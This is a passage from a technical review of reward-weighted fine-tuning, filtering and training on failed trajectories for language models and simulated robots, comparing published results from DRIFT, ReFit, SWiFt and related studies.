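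*Filter-then-Weight* (2026) provides some direct evidence that weights change the student in normal fine-tuning. It filters the training examples for a language model, then gives the remaining examples graded weights, which it computes from gradients instead of rewards. The weights made results worse when the calculation ignored how the optimiser rescales gradients, and better when it took this into account.

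The number of epochs is only a rough guide to memorisation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that the loss of language-model reward models dropped sharply after each of three epochs, and interprets this as memorisation of the whole dataset. Those models only have to learn which of two responses people prefer, and that is much less to memorise than a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

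The student's size does not reliably predict whether the weights will matter either. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) argues that weights keep their effect when small networks learn to imitate a controller from large amounts of data, because such networks can rarely fit all of it. But even a small language model has billions of parameters. Kopiczko and colleagues found that their smallest student, Qwen3-4B, memorised fastest, matching 96.1% of training tokens after eight epochs, compared with 92.2% for Olmo3-7B. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which may explain part of the difference.

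Kopiczko and colleagues recommend repeating a small dataset until the student has nearly memorised it, because benchmark scores stopped improving at that point. A developer who follows this advice with one trace per prompt would probably gain little from graded weights, and choosing which traces to include would matter more.

### Tripling the loss or repeating the trajectory

A developer can give a trajectory a weight of 3 by multiplying its loss by three or by including it three times. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for training language models, treats these as separate operations, applying the first when it computes gradients and the second when it samples the data. Repetition is common in pretraining. In one example from *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers discard the worst 40% of a set of web text and repeat the best 5% seven times.

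Tripling an example's loss and repeating the example three times add the same amount to the loss over an epoch. If every update used the whole dataset, the two methods would be identical. In practice, each update uses a small batch. Tripling the loss then produces one large step, while repetition produces three normal steps at different times, each starting from a student that the previous steps have changed.

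*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows how the large steps can lead training to the worse of two solutions. In its example, there is a single parameter and two groups of data. One group pulls the parameter towards −1 and the other towards 1, which is the better solution. The second group should have 60% of the influence but supplies only 10% of the samples, so each of its samples gets a weight of 6. At a learning rate of 0.5, a sample with a weight of 1 halves the distance to the solution, while a sample with a weight of 6 overshoots and doubles it. After a few such steps the parameter ends up at −1, even if it started next to 1. Drawing samples from the second group 60% of the time avoids the problem. The paper's stability condition allows a learning rate of up to 2 with resampling but only 1/3 with weights.

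The noise also grows as the weights become more uneven. If all gradients are about the same size and each update uses one trajectory, the average squared update is larger with weighting than with resampling. The ratio between them is the number of trajectories divided by the effective sample size, which is about 3 in the four-trajectory example with β = 0.2.

An and colleagues found the same advantage for resampling in small networks trained with Adam. The networks predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account, and scored 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with resampling on a standard measure of ranking quality (where 1 is perfect). They did not test language models, where larger batches and lower learning rates may reduce the difference.

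Repetition also avoids two problems from the previous section. Three copies still count three times when the code divides by the sum of the weights in a batch of one, and gradient clipping clips each copy's gradient separately instead of shrinking one large gradient. However, repeating trajectories takes more computing time. For fractional weights, the developer can sample trajectories with probability proportional to their weights.

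Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* that repetition adds no new solutions to their data. They drew 3,000 training examples from 1,422 successful agent runs. Training on these raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line tasks, from 47.9% to 53.6%, while training on 1,500 examples drawn the same way raised it to 50.6%. They leave it to future work to separate the benefit of additional distinct runs from that of repeats. The memorisation argument still applies to repeated trajectories, since the student just memorises them sooner.

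### Samples per prompt and number of epochs

A developer who wants weights to have a lasting effect should collect several trajectories per prompt and keep at least two with different rewards. If filtering leaves only one trajectory per prompt, different positive weights mainly affect the order in which the student learns the trajectories. A trajectory that the student should never imitate needs a weight of 0, because the student would still learn it from a small positive weight, only more slowly.

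With one trajectory per prompt, the effect of the weighting depends on when training stops. Doubling the number of epochs or raising the learning rate brings the student closer to the point where the weights no longer matter, so a temperature that works well for two epochs may have very little effect over ten. To see how much effect is left, a developer can compare the student's average log-probability per token on high-weight and low-weight trajectories, before and after training. If both end up close to zero, the student has memorised both groups.

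## How much does weighting gain over equal treatment and over filtering?

When a dataset mixes good and bad trajectories, filtering can more than double a student's score compared with plain imitation. Graded weights add between zero and about thirteen points on top of filtering, averaged over each experiment's tasks, and they add least when the trajectories that pass the filter are equally good. The evidence is limited because only one group compared all three methods, on simulated robots. The main language-model experiments each omit one of the three.

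### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test trains the same student three times on the same trajectories, with the same amount of compute. One run weights all trajectories equally, one filters out the bad ones, and one uses graded weights. The gap between the first two runs measures the benefit of removing bad trajectories, and the gap between the last two measures what graded weights add beyond that.

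A weighted student's improvement over the model before training includes what imitation alone teaches, which can be a great deal, so it doesn't measure the gain over equal treatment or filtering. In one experiment described below, weighted training raises the score by 14.1 points, but training on the same data with equal weights raises it by 8.5, so the gain over equal treatment is 5.6 points.

The reward also needs more than two values, since linear weights are the same as filtering when every reward is 0 or 1.

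It is hard to compare filtering with training on all the trajectories at equal compute. If a filter keeps a tenth of the trajectories, one pass over those gives a tenth as many updates as one pass over the full set. Ten passes make up the difference but bring the student closer to memorising its data. Both choices affect the comparison, so a careful experiment would report both.

Small test sets are another problem. Suppose one student really solves 71% of problems and another 69%. To separate them by two standard errors, each needs to answer about 4,200 questions. With 290 questions, only gaps of about eight points stand out. (Giving both students the same questions helps, but usually not enough to make up for a test set that small.)

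### Simulated robots

Qin and Springenberg came closest to the full comparison, using recorded runs from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. They first trained a small network to imitate all the runs in a dataset, then fine-tuned it on the 10% with the highest total reward. To weight by quality, they sorted those top runs into three overlapping bins, so the best ones counted several times. A last version also multiplied the weights by the iw-SFT ratio. They could estimate the teacher's probabilities here because they had a network trained on all the teacher's runs.

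A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. The "training" datasets come from the practice runs of a reinforcement learning agent, so their quality varies widely.

| Dataset | All runs, equal | Top 10%, earlier paper | Top 10%, own run | Quality weights | Quality weights and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, training | 36.6 | 40.6 | 35.1 | 39.3 | 40.9 |
| Hopper, training | 18.1 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
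| Walker2d, training | 26.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 55.2 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 52.5 | 110.9 | 111.2 | 109.5 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.5 | 109.0 | 109.1 | 109.0 | 109.0 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 54.6 | 62.8 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 63.1 |

The cleanest test of the grades compares the "own run" and "quality weights" columns, because Qin and Springenberg ran both themselves, while the first two columns of scores come from an earlier paper. On the three training datasets, the averages are 26.9 for plain imitation, 57.6 for filtering and 63.5 for quality weights, so filtering accounts for about 31 of the 37 points gained over plain imitation. On the three expert datasets, the averages are 71.7, 104.2 and 103.6, so the grades add nothing beyond filtering.

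The "expert" datasets probably contain weaker runs too. A network that imitated only experts should score about 100, but plain imitation scored little more than half of that on two of the three datasets. The filter evidently removed the weaker runs, so nearly every remaining run was good.

In Qin and Springenberg's table, quality weighting beats the better of the two filtered scores on only two of the seven datasets, Hopper and Walker2d from training runs. This does not support their claim that quality weighting clearly beats filtering on every task. The added ratio makes a large difference only on the Walker2d training data, where the score rises from 66.2 to 75.8.

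Both treatments score lower than full reinforcement learning on some of these tasks. The best of the four reinforcement learning methods in the comparison scored 95.0 on the Hopper training data and 87.6 on the maze.

Filtering can also throw away so much data that very little is left to learn from. In another task, a robot arm has to handle several objects in the right order in a simulated kitchen. A network that imitated a full set of successful demonstrations scored 62.5, while one trained only on a top 5% selection scored 28.9.

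Starting from a network that had already learned parts of the task helped. That network scored 37.0 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on the selected 5% raised the score to 45.6 with equal weights, 58.2 with quality weights, and 61.8 with the ratio. The selection included runs that completed only some of the steps, so the grades could separate better runs from worse ones. But each score averages only three training runs, and the standard deviations are 8.5 for equal weights and 6.2 for quality weights. The 12.6-point gain from quality weights over equal weights is therefore only about two standard errors.

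### DRIFT against equal weights

Mu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between weighting and equal treatment for language models. They trained two copies of the same model on the same conversations, one with DRIFT's exponential weights and the other with every weight set to 1. Each conversation has up to five attempts at a problem, and both copies learn only from the last attempt.

All the training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three of general knowledge and science. UFO is an online reinforcement learning method that collects new conversations throughout training.

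| Student | Before training | Equal weights | DRIFT | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 54.9 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 67.9 |

The weights add 5.6 points for each of the first two students and 2.7 for the third. These gains are 40% of the total improvement for Qwen2.5-3B and about three quarters for the other two. DRIFT scores within a point of UFO and uses only slightly more GPU time than equal weighting.

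DRIFT's return rewards solving the problem quickly and penalizes giving the same answer twice. A correct first attempt earns 1, a correct second attempt 0.9, a correct third 0.81, and so on. Mu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-3B without the repetition penalty, which makes it possible to separate the two incentives.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | DRIFT without the penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
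| MATH | 53.3 | 53.4 | 55.9 |
| MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.8 | 58.2 |
| TheoremQA | 33.1 | 32.6 | 34.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 78.2 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.0 | 67.5 | 72.7 |
| Average | 54.9 | 58.0 | 60.5 |

Without the penalty, weighting by success and speed makes almost no difference in mathematics, the subject of the training problems. The average over the three mathematics benchmarks rises only from 46.7 to 47.3, and the two scores on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, are nearly the same. The MATH-500 score rises by 2.2 points, but the standard error of a difference on 500 problems is about three points.

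The larger gains are on the other three benchmarks, which are multiple choice. A student with five attempts at a question with four options will always get it right if it never repeats an answer. So a student can improve its score just by changing its answer more often. Mu and colleagues say UFO helps models guess by elimination in this way, most noticeably Llama-3.1-8B.

DRIFT's gains fit this explanation, because they are larger when questions have fewer options. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, DRIFT reduces the number of questions that Qwen2.5-3B fails to solve by 35% compared with equal weights. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten, the reduction is 8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reductions are 23% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on MMLU-Pro. A model can learn to try a new answer after an error, which is useful when feedback is available, without learning more science.

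The penalty seems to help in mathematics, where elimination is useless. It raises the MATH score by 2.5 points and first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 38.6%. Much of DRIFT's advantage thus comes from what the reward measures, so a developer who copied the exponential weights but used a simpler reward should expect a smaller gain.

No version of the experiment trains only on the successful conversations with equal weights, so it cannot show whether DRIFT beats filtering. The two methods would differ less than the formula suggests, because both take most or all of the weight away from the failures, which make up about a quarter of the conversations, and most of the benefit may come from that. They differ in how they weight the successes. DRIFT gives a conversation that succeeds at the first attempt 2.7 times the weight of one that succeeds at the second and 31 times the weight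 of one that succeeds at the fifth, while a filter would weight them all equally.

The closest run to filtering is a version of STaR that keeps only conversations in which the second attempt is correct. It averages 55.1 on Qwen2.5-3B and 52.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is 0.2 and 2.5 points above equal weights and well below DRIFT. But it trains on different conversations, with at most two attempts, and leaves out problems that the model solves on the first attempt or only on the third.

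Weighted fine-tuning may also be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 100 steps with DRIFT and then 100 with UFO, and it scored 2.3 points higher than with 200 steps of UFO alone. Starting with ordinary supervised fine-tuning was no better than UFO alone. This matters for recipes like *Marathoner*'s, which put a stage of equally weighted imitation before reinforcement learning, but the evidence is one experiment on one small model.

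### ReFit and SWiFt against filtering

In *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite comparison, testing weighting against filtering but not against equal weights. (The paper is a later version of *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, with the same accuracy figures.) They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three-turn conversations, with 500 tasks from each of six benchmarks. A GPT-4o judge scored each conversation, and every method used the same conversations and scores.

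ReFit uses the score as a linear weight, and SWiFt standardises the score for each task. The filter comes from an earlier method, STaR-GATE, and keeps only the highest-scoring conversations for imitation. The model has to write out its reasoning in a set format in thinking mode but not in standard mode. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Filter, thinking | ReFit, thinking | SWiFt, thinking | Filter, standard | ReFit, standard | SWiFt, standard |
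|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 69.9 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 65.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| SciQA (science) | 81.9 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| CoSQL (database queries) | 61.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| MathDial (mathematics tutoring) | 4.7 | 8.7 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
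| Average | 57.3 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 66.2 |

SWiFt beats the filter in ten of the twelve comparisons, and ReFit beats the filter in nine. Their advantage is much larger with thinking, where ReFit leads the filter by 6.1 points on average and SWiFt by 8.6. In standard mode, ReFit and the filter are level on average, and SWiFt leads by 2.0 points. The error margins suggest that each benchmark has between 120 and 300 test questions. In standard mode, none of SWiFt's leads over the filter exceeds two standard errors.

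On ARC, the filter does best in standard mode (79.7%) and SWiFt does best with thinking (79.9%), so a developer who can choose the mode would gain almost nothing from weighting.

The filter may do so badly in thinking mode because the filtered model follows the reasoning format less often, in 90.7% of cases on average compared with 97.8% for SWiFt. It falls furthest behind in following the format on ARC, MMLU and SciQA, where it is also about ten points less accurate than SWiFt. Both gaps are smaller on OpenBookQA and CoSQL. MathDial does not fit this pattern, since both models nearly always follow the format there.

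The filtered model may simply have had less training. ReFit and SWiFt make one pass over the whole dataset. If the filtered model also makes one pass, but only over the conversations the filter keeps, it gets fewer updates. The amount of data matters in these experiments. When Mukherjee and colleagues doubled ReFit's sample on ARC from 1,000 to 2,000, its accuracy rose from 73.0% to 75.4% with thinking and from 67.2% to 76.3% without. Less training could explain much of why the filtered model does worse, and training it for more passes would test this.

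The missing equal-weight run matters more than usual because ReFit is probably close to plain imitation already. On ARC, the judge's scores for the ReFit model average about 7 out of 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the training conversations had a similar spread, the linear weights would have an effective sample size of 90% of the dataset. ReFit's lead over the filter would then be weak evidence that weighting helps, because it might only mean that imitating all the conversations works better than imitating some of them.

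Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a second filter, which adds a distillation step to the first. With thinking, this raised accuracy from 69.9% to 75.8% on ARC and from 81.9% to 90.3% on SciQA. On OpenBookQA it reached 69.0%, slightly ahead of SWiFt. But on CoSQL it lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 49.2%, and in standard mode accuracy fell to 20.8%. SWiFt wins nine of twelve comparisons against the better filter on each benchmark.

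#### The judge's scores

The weights were meant to raise the training reward, which was the judge's overall score rather than accuracy. The methods are nearly tied on the overall score.

| Average over six benchmarks | Before training | Filter | ReFit | SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, thinking | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.55 |
| Judge's score, standard | 5.64 | 5.93 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Accuracy, thinking | 28.6% | 57.3% | 63.4% | 65.9% |
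| Accuracy, standard | 34.6% | 64.1% | 64.2% | 66.2% |

With thinking, SWiFt more than doubled the model's accuracy but raised its average reward by only 0.05 points out of 10. On MMLU and CoSQL, the untrained model has the highest judge's score in the results table, although it gets the fewest answers right. The judge's scores therefore barely reflect whatever the students learned that made them so much more accurate. Imitation without weights could have taught them the same thing, for example if the untrained model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

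The mismatch between the judge's score and accuracy is clearest on MathDial. In thinking mode, the filtered model has the highest score, 2.46, but the lowest accuracy of any trained model, 4.7%. SWiFt has the highest accuracy, 19.3%, and a score of 1.88.

Mukherjee and colleagues report major gains in both reward and language quality. That description is fair for the gains over DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, but it overstates the gain over filtering.

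SWiFt and ReFit also came first on ARC in thinking mode when a second judge, Claude 4 Opus, scored the results, but this is weak evidence. For both the filtered and the untrained model, all six of Claude's scores differ from GPT-4o's by exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 point, and the error margins are identical. Two judges scoring independently would be very unlikely to produce this, so the rows for these models may contain a mistake.

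#### Smaller tests

In two further experiments, the model asked clarifying questions before answering. SWiFt and ReFit scored between 24% and 28%, compared with 10% and 14% for the distilled filter. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option multiple-choice benchmarks, so the weighted models may just have given a valid answer more often. Each result also rests on only about 50 questions.

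In longer conversations, ReFit's linear weights did better than SWiFt's standardised ones. Across four conversation lengths, from four to ten turns, ReFit answered 56 of 60 OpenBookQA questions correctly and SWiFt answered 48. At ten turns, ReFit answered 13 of 15 correctly and SWiFt answered 9. SWiFt is usually ahead in the main results, however, and 15 questions per length are too few to settle which is better.

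Mukherjee and colleagues expected a larger gap between SWiFt and ReFit in the main results, since SWiFt removes differences in scale. They suggest that the optimiser partly makes up for badly scaled rewards in ReFit. The optimiser can correct the overall size of the updates, but it cannot restore differences between trajectories that linear weights have made small.

### Do the gains follow the spread of rewards?

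In theory, the gain from linear weights is the variance of the rewards divided by their mean, so graded weights should help only where rewards differ. After filtering, weighting can gain only from reward differences among the remaining trajectories.

Suppose a filter keeps three runs that score 60, 80 and 100, and quality weighting counts them once, twice and three times. The target's average score rises from 80 to 86.7. If the three runs score 108, 110 and 112, the same weights raise the average only from 110 to 110.7. The robot results show a similar pattern, with quality weights adding 4.2 to 7.4 points on each of the three training datasets and giving no gain on the expert ones.

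DRIFT offers a more direct test, because Mu and colleagues varied the number of conversations per problem while keeping the batch size and number of updates fixed. With fewer conversations per problem, the rewards for each problem are more often nearly equal, and so are the weights. As the theory predicts, results fell towards those of the equal-weight student as the number of conversations per problem decreased.

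The temperature β has a similar effect. Setting it well above 0.1 flattened the weights and reduced the gain from repeated attempts. A β well below 0.1 also hurt, because a few conversations dominated and training became less stable. So a wide spread of weights is useful only while enough trajectories still carry meaningful weight.

The differences between the student models in DRIFT also fit the idea that weighting helps less when returns vary less. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.4% of the mathematics problems within five attempts, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 32.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B therefore probably produced more conversations that succeeded on the first attempt, which would make its returns vary less, and it gained about half as much from the weights as the other two models. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence.

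The ReFit and SWiFt results show no such pattern. In thinking mode, the judge's scores for SWiFt vary least, relative to their average, on SciQA, where SWiFt's lead over the filter is 10.6 points. They vary about twice as much on OpenBookQA, where the lead is 2.7 points. This test is crude because it uses the spread across different questions after training, while the theory concerns the spread among attempts at the same question in the training data. A developer can measure the latter before choosing a method.

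### The results side by side

The table below adds three comparisons from earlier sections to the ones above. Scores are comparable only within a row, and a dash marks a treatment the experiment left out.

However, as described in the previous section, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' filter did slightly better than exponential weights on simulated robots. Graded weights therefore do not reliably beat a well-chosen filter, even on the kind of task where they have done best.

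| Experiment | Equal | Filtered | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Springenberg, three robots, training runs | 26.9 | 57.6 | 63.5 |
| Qin and Springenberg, three robots, expert runs | 71.7 | 104.2 | 103.6 |
| Qin and Springenberg, kitchen, fine-tuning on the top 5% | — | 45.6 | 58.2 |
| Mu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 54.9 | — | 60.5 |
| Mu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | — | 55.6 |
| Mu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | — | 68.3 |
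| Mukherjee and colleagues, thinking | — | 57.3 | 63.4 (linear), 65.9 (standardised) |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, standard | — | 64.1 | 64.2 (linear), 66.2 (standardised) |
| Lee and colleagues, nine robot datasets | 69.6 | — | 71.8 (linear), 78.3 (exponential) |
| Feng and colleagues, three robots | 82.3 | — | 89.0 |
| Zeng and colleagues, video planning, weights on single turns | 62.0 | — | 64.5 |

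## When are failed trajectories worth imitating?

Failed trajectories are worth imitating when most of their steps are sound and the student has yet to learn how to approach the task. In a study of mathematics, students trained only on failures improved about 95% as much as students trained only on successes. In a study of software repair, they improved 87% to 90% as much. Filtering out failures can therefore do more harm than good if it leaves too little data or removes the hard prompts. When successes are plentiful, experiments have given mixed results on whether adding whole failures helps, and leaving out only the bad steps looks more promising.

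### Wrong answers in mathematics

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct attempts and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained one copy of each student model on the correct attempts and another on the incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the usual loss. Its last column is the gain from incorrect attempts divided by the gain from correct ones.

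| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Yu and colleagues also trained every student with a loss that sums token probabilities instead of their logarithms. Across both losses, students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the other students' accuracy and 94.7% of their gain. The pattern held with a Gemma teacher, with the long traces that Qwen3-4B writes in thinking mode, and with science questions as training data. The largest gap in these tests was 2.1 points.

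The reward-tilted target does not predict this result. Keeping only the failures means giving each failure a weight of 1 and each success a weight of 0, so a student that matched the target would solve none of the training problems. Yet Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before it trained on wrong answers to them, and 34.6% afterwards. Training on correct answers raised the figure to 36.4%. These students trained for only three epochs, probably too few to memorise the traces, and they evidently learned the teacher's way of working before they learned its mistakes.

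Yu and colleagues conclude that imitating long reasoning mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into a step-by-step argument. Their results for repeated attempts support this. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 6.9% of problems on an average attempt but 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces nearly quadrupled the average but raised the 16-attempt rate only to 57.5%, and training on incorrect traces raised that rate to 56.1%. The student could already solve many of these problems occasionally, and training mostly made it more reliable. When two larger students trained only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight, they improved about as much as when they trained on 3,000 random problems.

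Many of the failures were also nearly right. One problem asks for the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. In the failed trace, the teacher correctly cancels almost everything but starts counting at 2 instead of 1, so it answers 503/2 instead of 502. The rest of the argument would fit in a correct solution. Yu and colleagues warn that their conclusion applies best to local errors like this one, because the traces came from a competent teacher and only the final answers were judged. Traces that ramble or contradict themselves could do more harm.

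The comparison is also confounded by problem difficulty. A problem that the teacher solves 15 times out of 16 adds 15 traces to the correct set and one to the incorrect set, so the incorrect set leans towards harder problems. Training on harder problems might make up for the errors in the traces. The effect is probably small, because the choice of problems mattered little in a separate experiment, where students learned as much from 500 problems with 128 attempts each as from 16,000 problems with four attempts each.

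Adding incorrect traces helped more when there were fewer correct ones. With 512 correct traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4%. Adding five incorrect traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%, about the same as training on all 22,222 correct traces.

However, both runs lasted 15 epochs, so training on the larger set also took six times as many updates. At the usual batch size of 128, the 512 correct traces give only 60 updates. Training on them for 90 epochs instead would show how much of the six-point gain came from the failures.

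### Failed runs of software agents

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on coding agents. Their data came from SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 agent runs, 61% of which failed. They took 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on various combinations of these, and tested each student seven times on SWE-bench Verified. A masked step stays in the trajectory as context, but the student does not train on it.

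| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failures | 27.7% or 28.5% |
| Failures, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes | 30.9% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in the failures | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Training on successes improved the score by 23.9 points over the untrained model. Training on failures alone improved it by 20.7 points in a single run (87% as much) and by 21.5 points on average across three runs (90%).

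Here, however, adding failed trajectories to the successful ones doubled the data but lowered the score by 2.4 points. Two students trained on the same data with different random seeds differ by about 1.1 points on average, so the drop is probably real but not large.

Results from other experiments with agents are mixed. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a teacher's command-line runs with training on only the successful ones. On tasks in a single workspace, filtering cut the data from 35,100 runs to 25,400 and left the score almost unchanged, at 56.4 against 56.0. On harder tasks that span several workspaces, it cut the data from 7,100 runs to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. The margins of error are between two and three points, so even this gain is uncertain. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to run machine learning experiments, the best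 training set contained only the runs that beat a baseline program.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-8B. On synthetic command-line tasks, training on every run worked significantly better than training on only the successful ones, which made up less than half of the data. The paper suggests that failed runs show the student realistic errors and ways to recover from them. *Terminal-World* (2026) also describes failed runs as critical to its results, and found that pushing the student away from them made the student worse.

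### What decides whether failures help

#### How much of the failure is sound

A pass-or-fail reward gives little information about any single step of a long run. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of being a fatal mistake, independent of the other steps. A run of 22 steps then succeeds 51% of the time, and a failed run contains 1.35 mistakes on average, so about 94% of the steps in failed runs are sound. A run of 100 steps succeeds only 5% of the time, but 97% of the steps in failed runs are sound. Keeping only the successful runs would discard 95% of these long runs to remove a few bad steps from each.

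Real failures are worse than this because one mistake leads to others. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug may spend the rest of its run editing the wrong file. Even so, when Slinko and colleagues labelled 20 runs by hand, they classified up to 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes, which leaves about three sound steps for every bad one.

Filtering out the bad runs can more than double the score when those runs are poor throughout, as with the simulated robots' practice runs in the previous section.

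Some developers judge how the agent worked separately from whether the run succeeded. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps a failed run if the agent learned something from its environment, for example by ruling out an approach or finding the cause of a problem. It rejects runs in which the agent keeps ignoring feedback, repeats useless actions or relies on forbidden shortcuts.

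The outcome still matters when trajectories are judged by their process. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trains agents to fine-tune other models. Its student scored 26.1 after filtering by outcome, 30.7 after filtering by behaviour and 53.3 after filtering by both. Filtering by outcome alone can keep passing runs that contain bad conduct, and filtering by behaviour alone can keep well-conducted runs that end in a poor model.

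#### Form or accuracy

A failed run can teach the form of a behaviour as well as a successful one can, including how to call tools, when to check a result and how to lay out a long argument. Most of Yu and colleagues' students were base models, which have had little practice in answering questions this way. Slinko and colleagues' student solved only 7% of problems before training, probably in large part because it lacked basic skill in working as an agent.

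A student that can already produce trajectories in the right form still needs to learn which choices are better, so its training data needs to distinguish failed runs from successful ones. In DRIFT, for example, the student trained on its own conversations, whose form it could already produce, and weighting them by reward worked better than weighting them equally.

If a model learns form first, it could make sense to train it on all trajectories and then only on successful ones. None of these experiments on failed trajectories tests that order. The simulated kitchen result in the previous section hints that it might help, because training on a small selection of runs worked better when the network had already learned parts of the task.

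#### Which prompts the filter removes

Filtering out failed runs changes the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the runs. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10%. Filtering cuts the hard prompts' share of the data from 50% to 10%. With four attempts per prompt, 66% of the hard prompts have no successful run and drop out of the data. With 16 attempts, 19% do. Dividing each run's weight by the total weight for its prompt restores the balance among the remaining prompts, but cannot bring back the missing ones.

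Imitating failed trajectories may have done damage in *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a reasoning model to think less about easy problems. The model wrote one trace for each of 1,000 difficult problems, and they shortened the traces for problems that a simpler model could solve with few or no hints. Only 421 of the traces reached the right answer.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
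|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| The 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

Because each problem had only one trace, filtering out wrong answers also removed those problems from the training set. The filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. On HMMT, another mathematics competition, the student trained only on correct traces generated 9,300 tokens per problem, compared with 15,600 for the student trained on all traces. The student trained only on correct traces seems to have learned to stop too early on problems that need long reasoning.

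The evidence is thin, however. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gaps are only two and six problems. The filtered student also trained on less than half as much data as the other student. Both students did much worse on AIME 2025 than the model they started from, so including the failures only made the decline on that test smaller.

The larger gap may be mostly due to chance. The student's scores before training are close to those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking in Fan and colleagues' main results, so the student was probably that model. In those results, the full method scores 59.4% on AIME 2025 but 32.7% on HMMT, slightly below the filtered student's 33.3%.

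Losing hard prompts to filtering need not matter if the student mainly needs to learn the form of the behaviour, as Yu and colleagues' experiments with easy problems suggest. It matters more when the length of the reasoning should depend on difficulty, because the student then needs examples of both easy and hard problems. A developer can check for this loss by comparing the mix of prompts and the trajectory lengths before and after filtering. The cleanest remedy is to collect more attempts at the prompts that would disappear. Another is to keep failures only for those prompts, much as DRIFT's normalisation does.

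### Weighting single steps

A developer who wants the sound part of a failure without its mistakes can give each step its own weight:

L = − Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

Here aᵢₜ is what the teacher wrote at step t of trajectory i, and hᵢₜ is everything before it. This changes the target. A trajectory weight makes whole runs more or less likely, whereas a step weight acts on each decision separately. For a given history h, the target is

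q(a | h) = μ(a | h) w(h, a) / Σ μ(a′ | h) w(h, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a′. The histories still come from the teacher, mistakes included. If the agent breaks a file at step 8 and repairs it at step 9, a weight of 0 on step 8 and 1 on step 9 trains the student to make the repair without training it to break the file. The student will make mistakes of its own, so it needs examples of what to do next.

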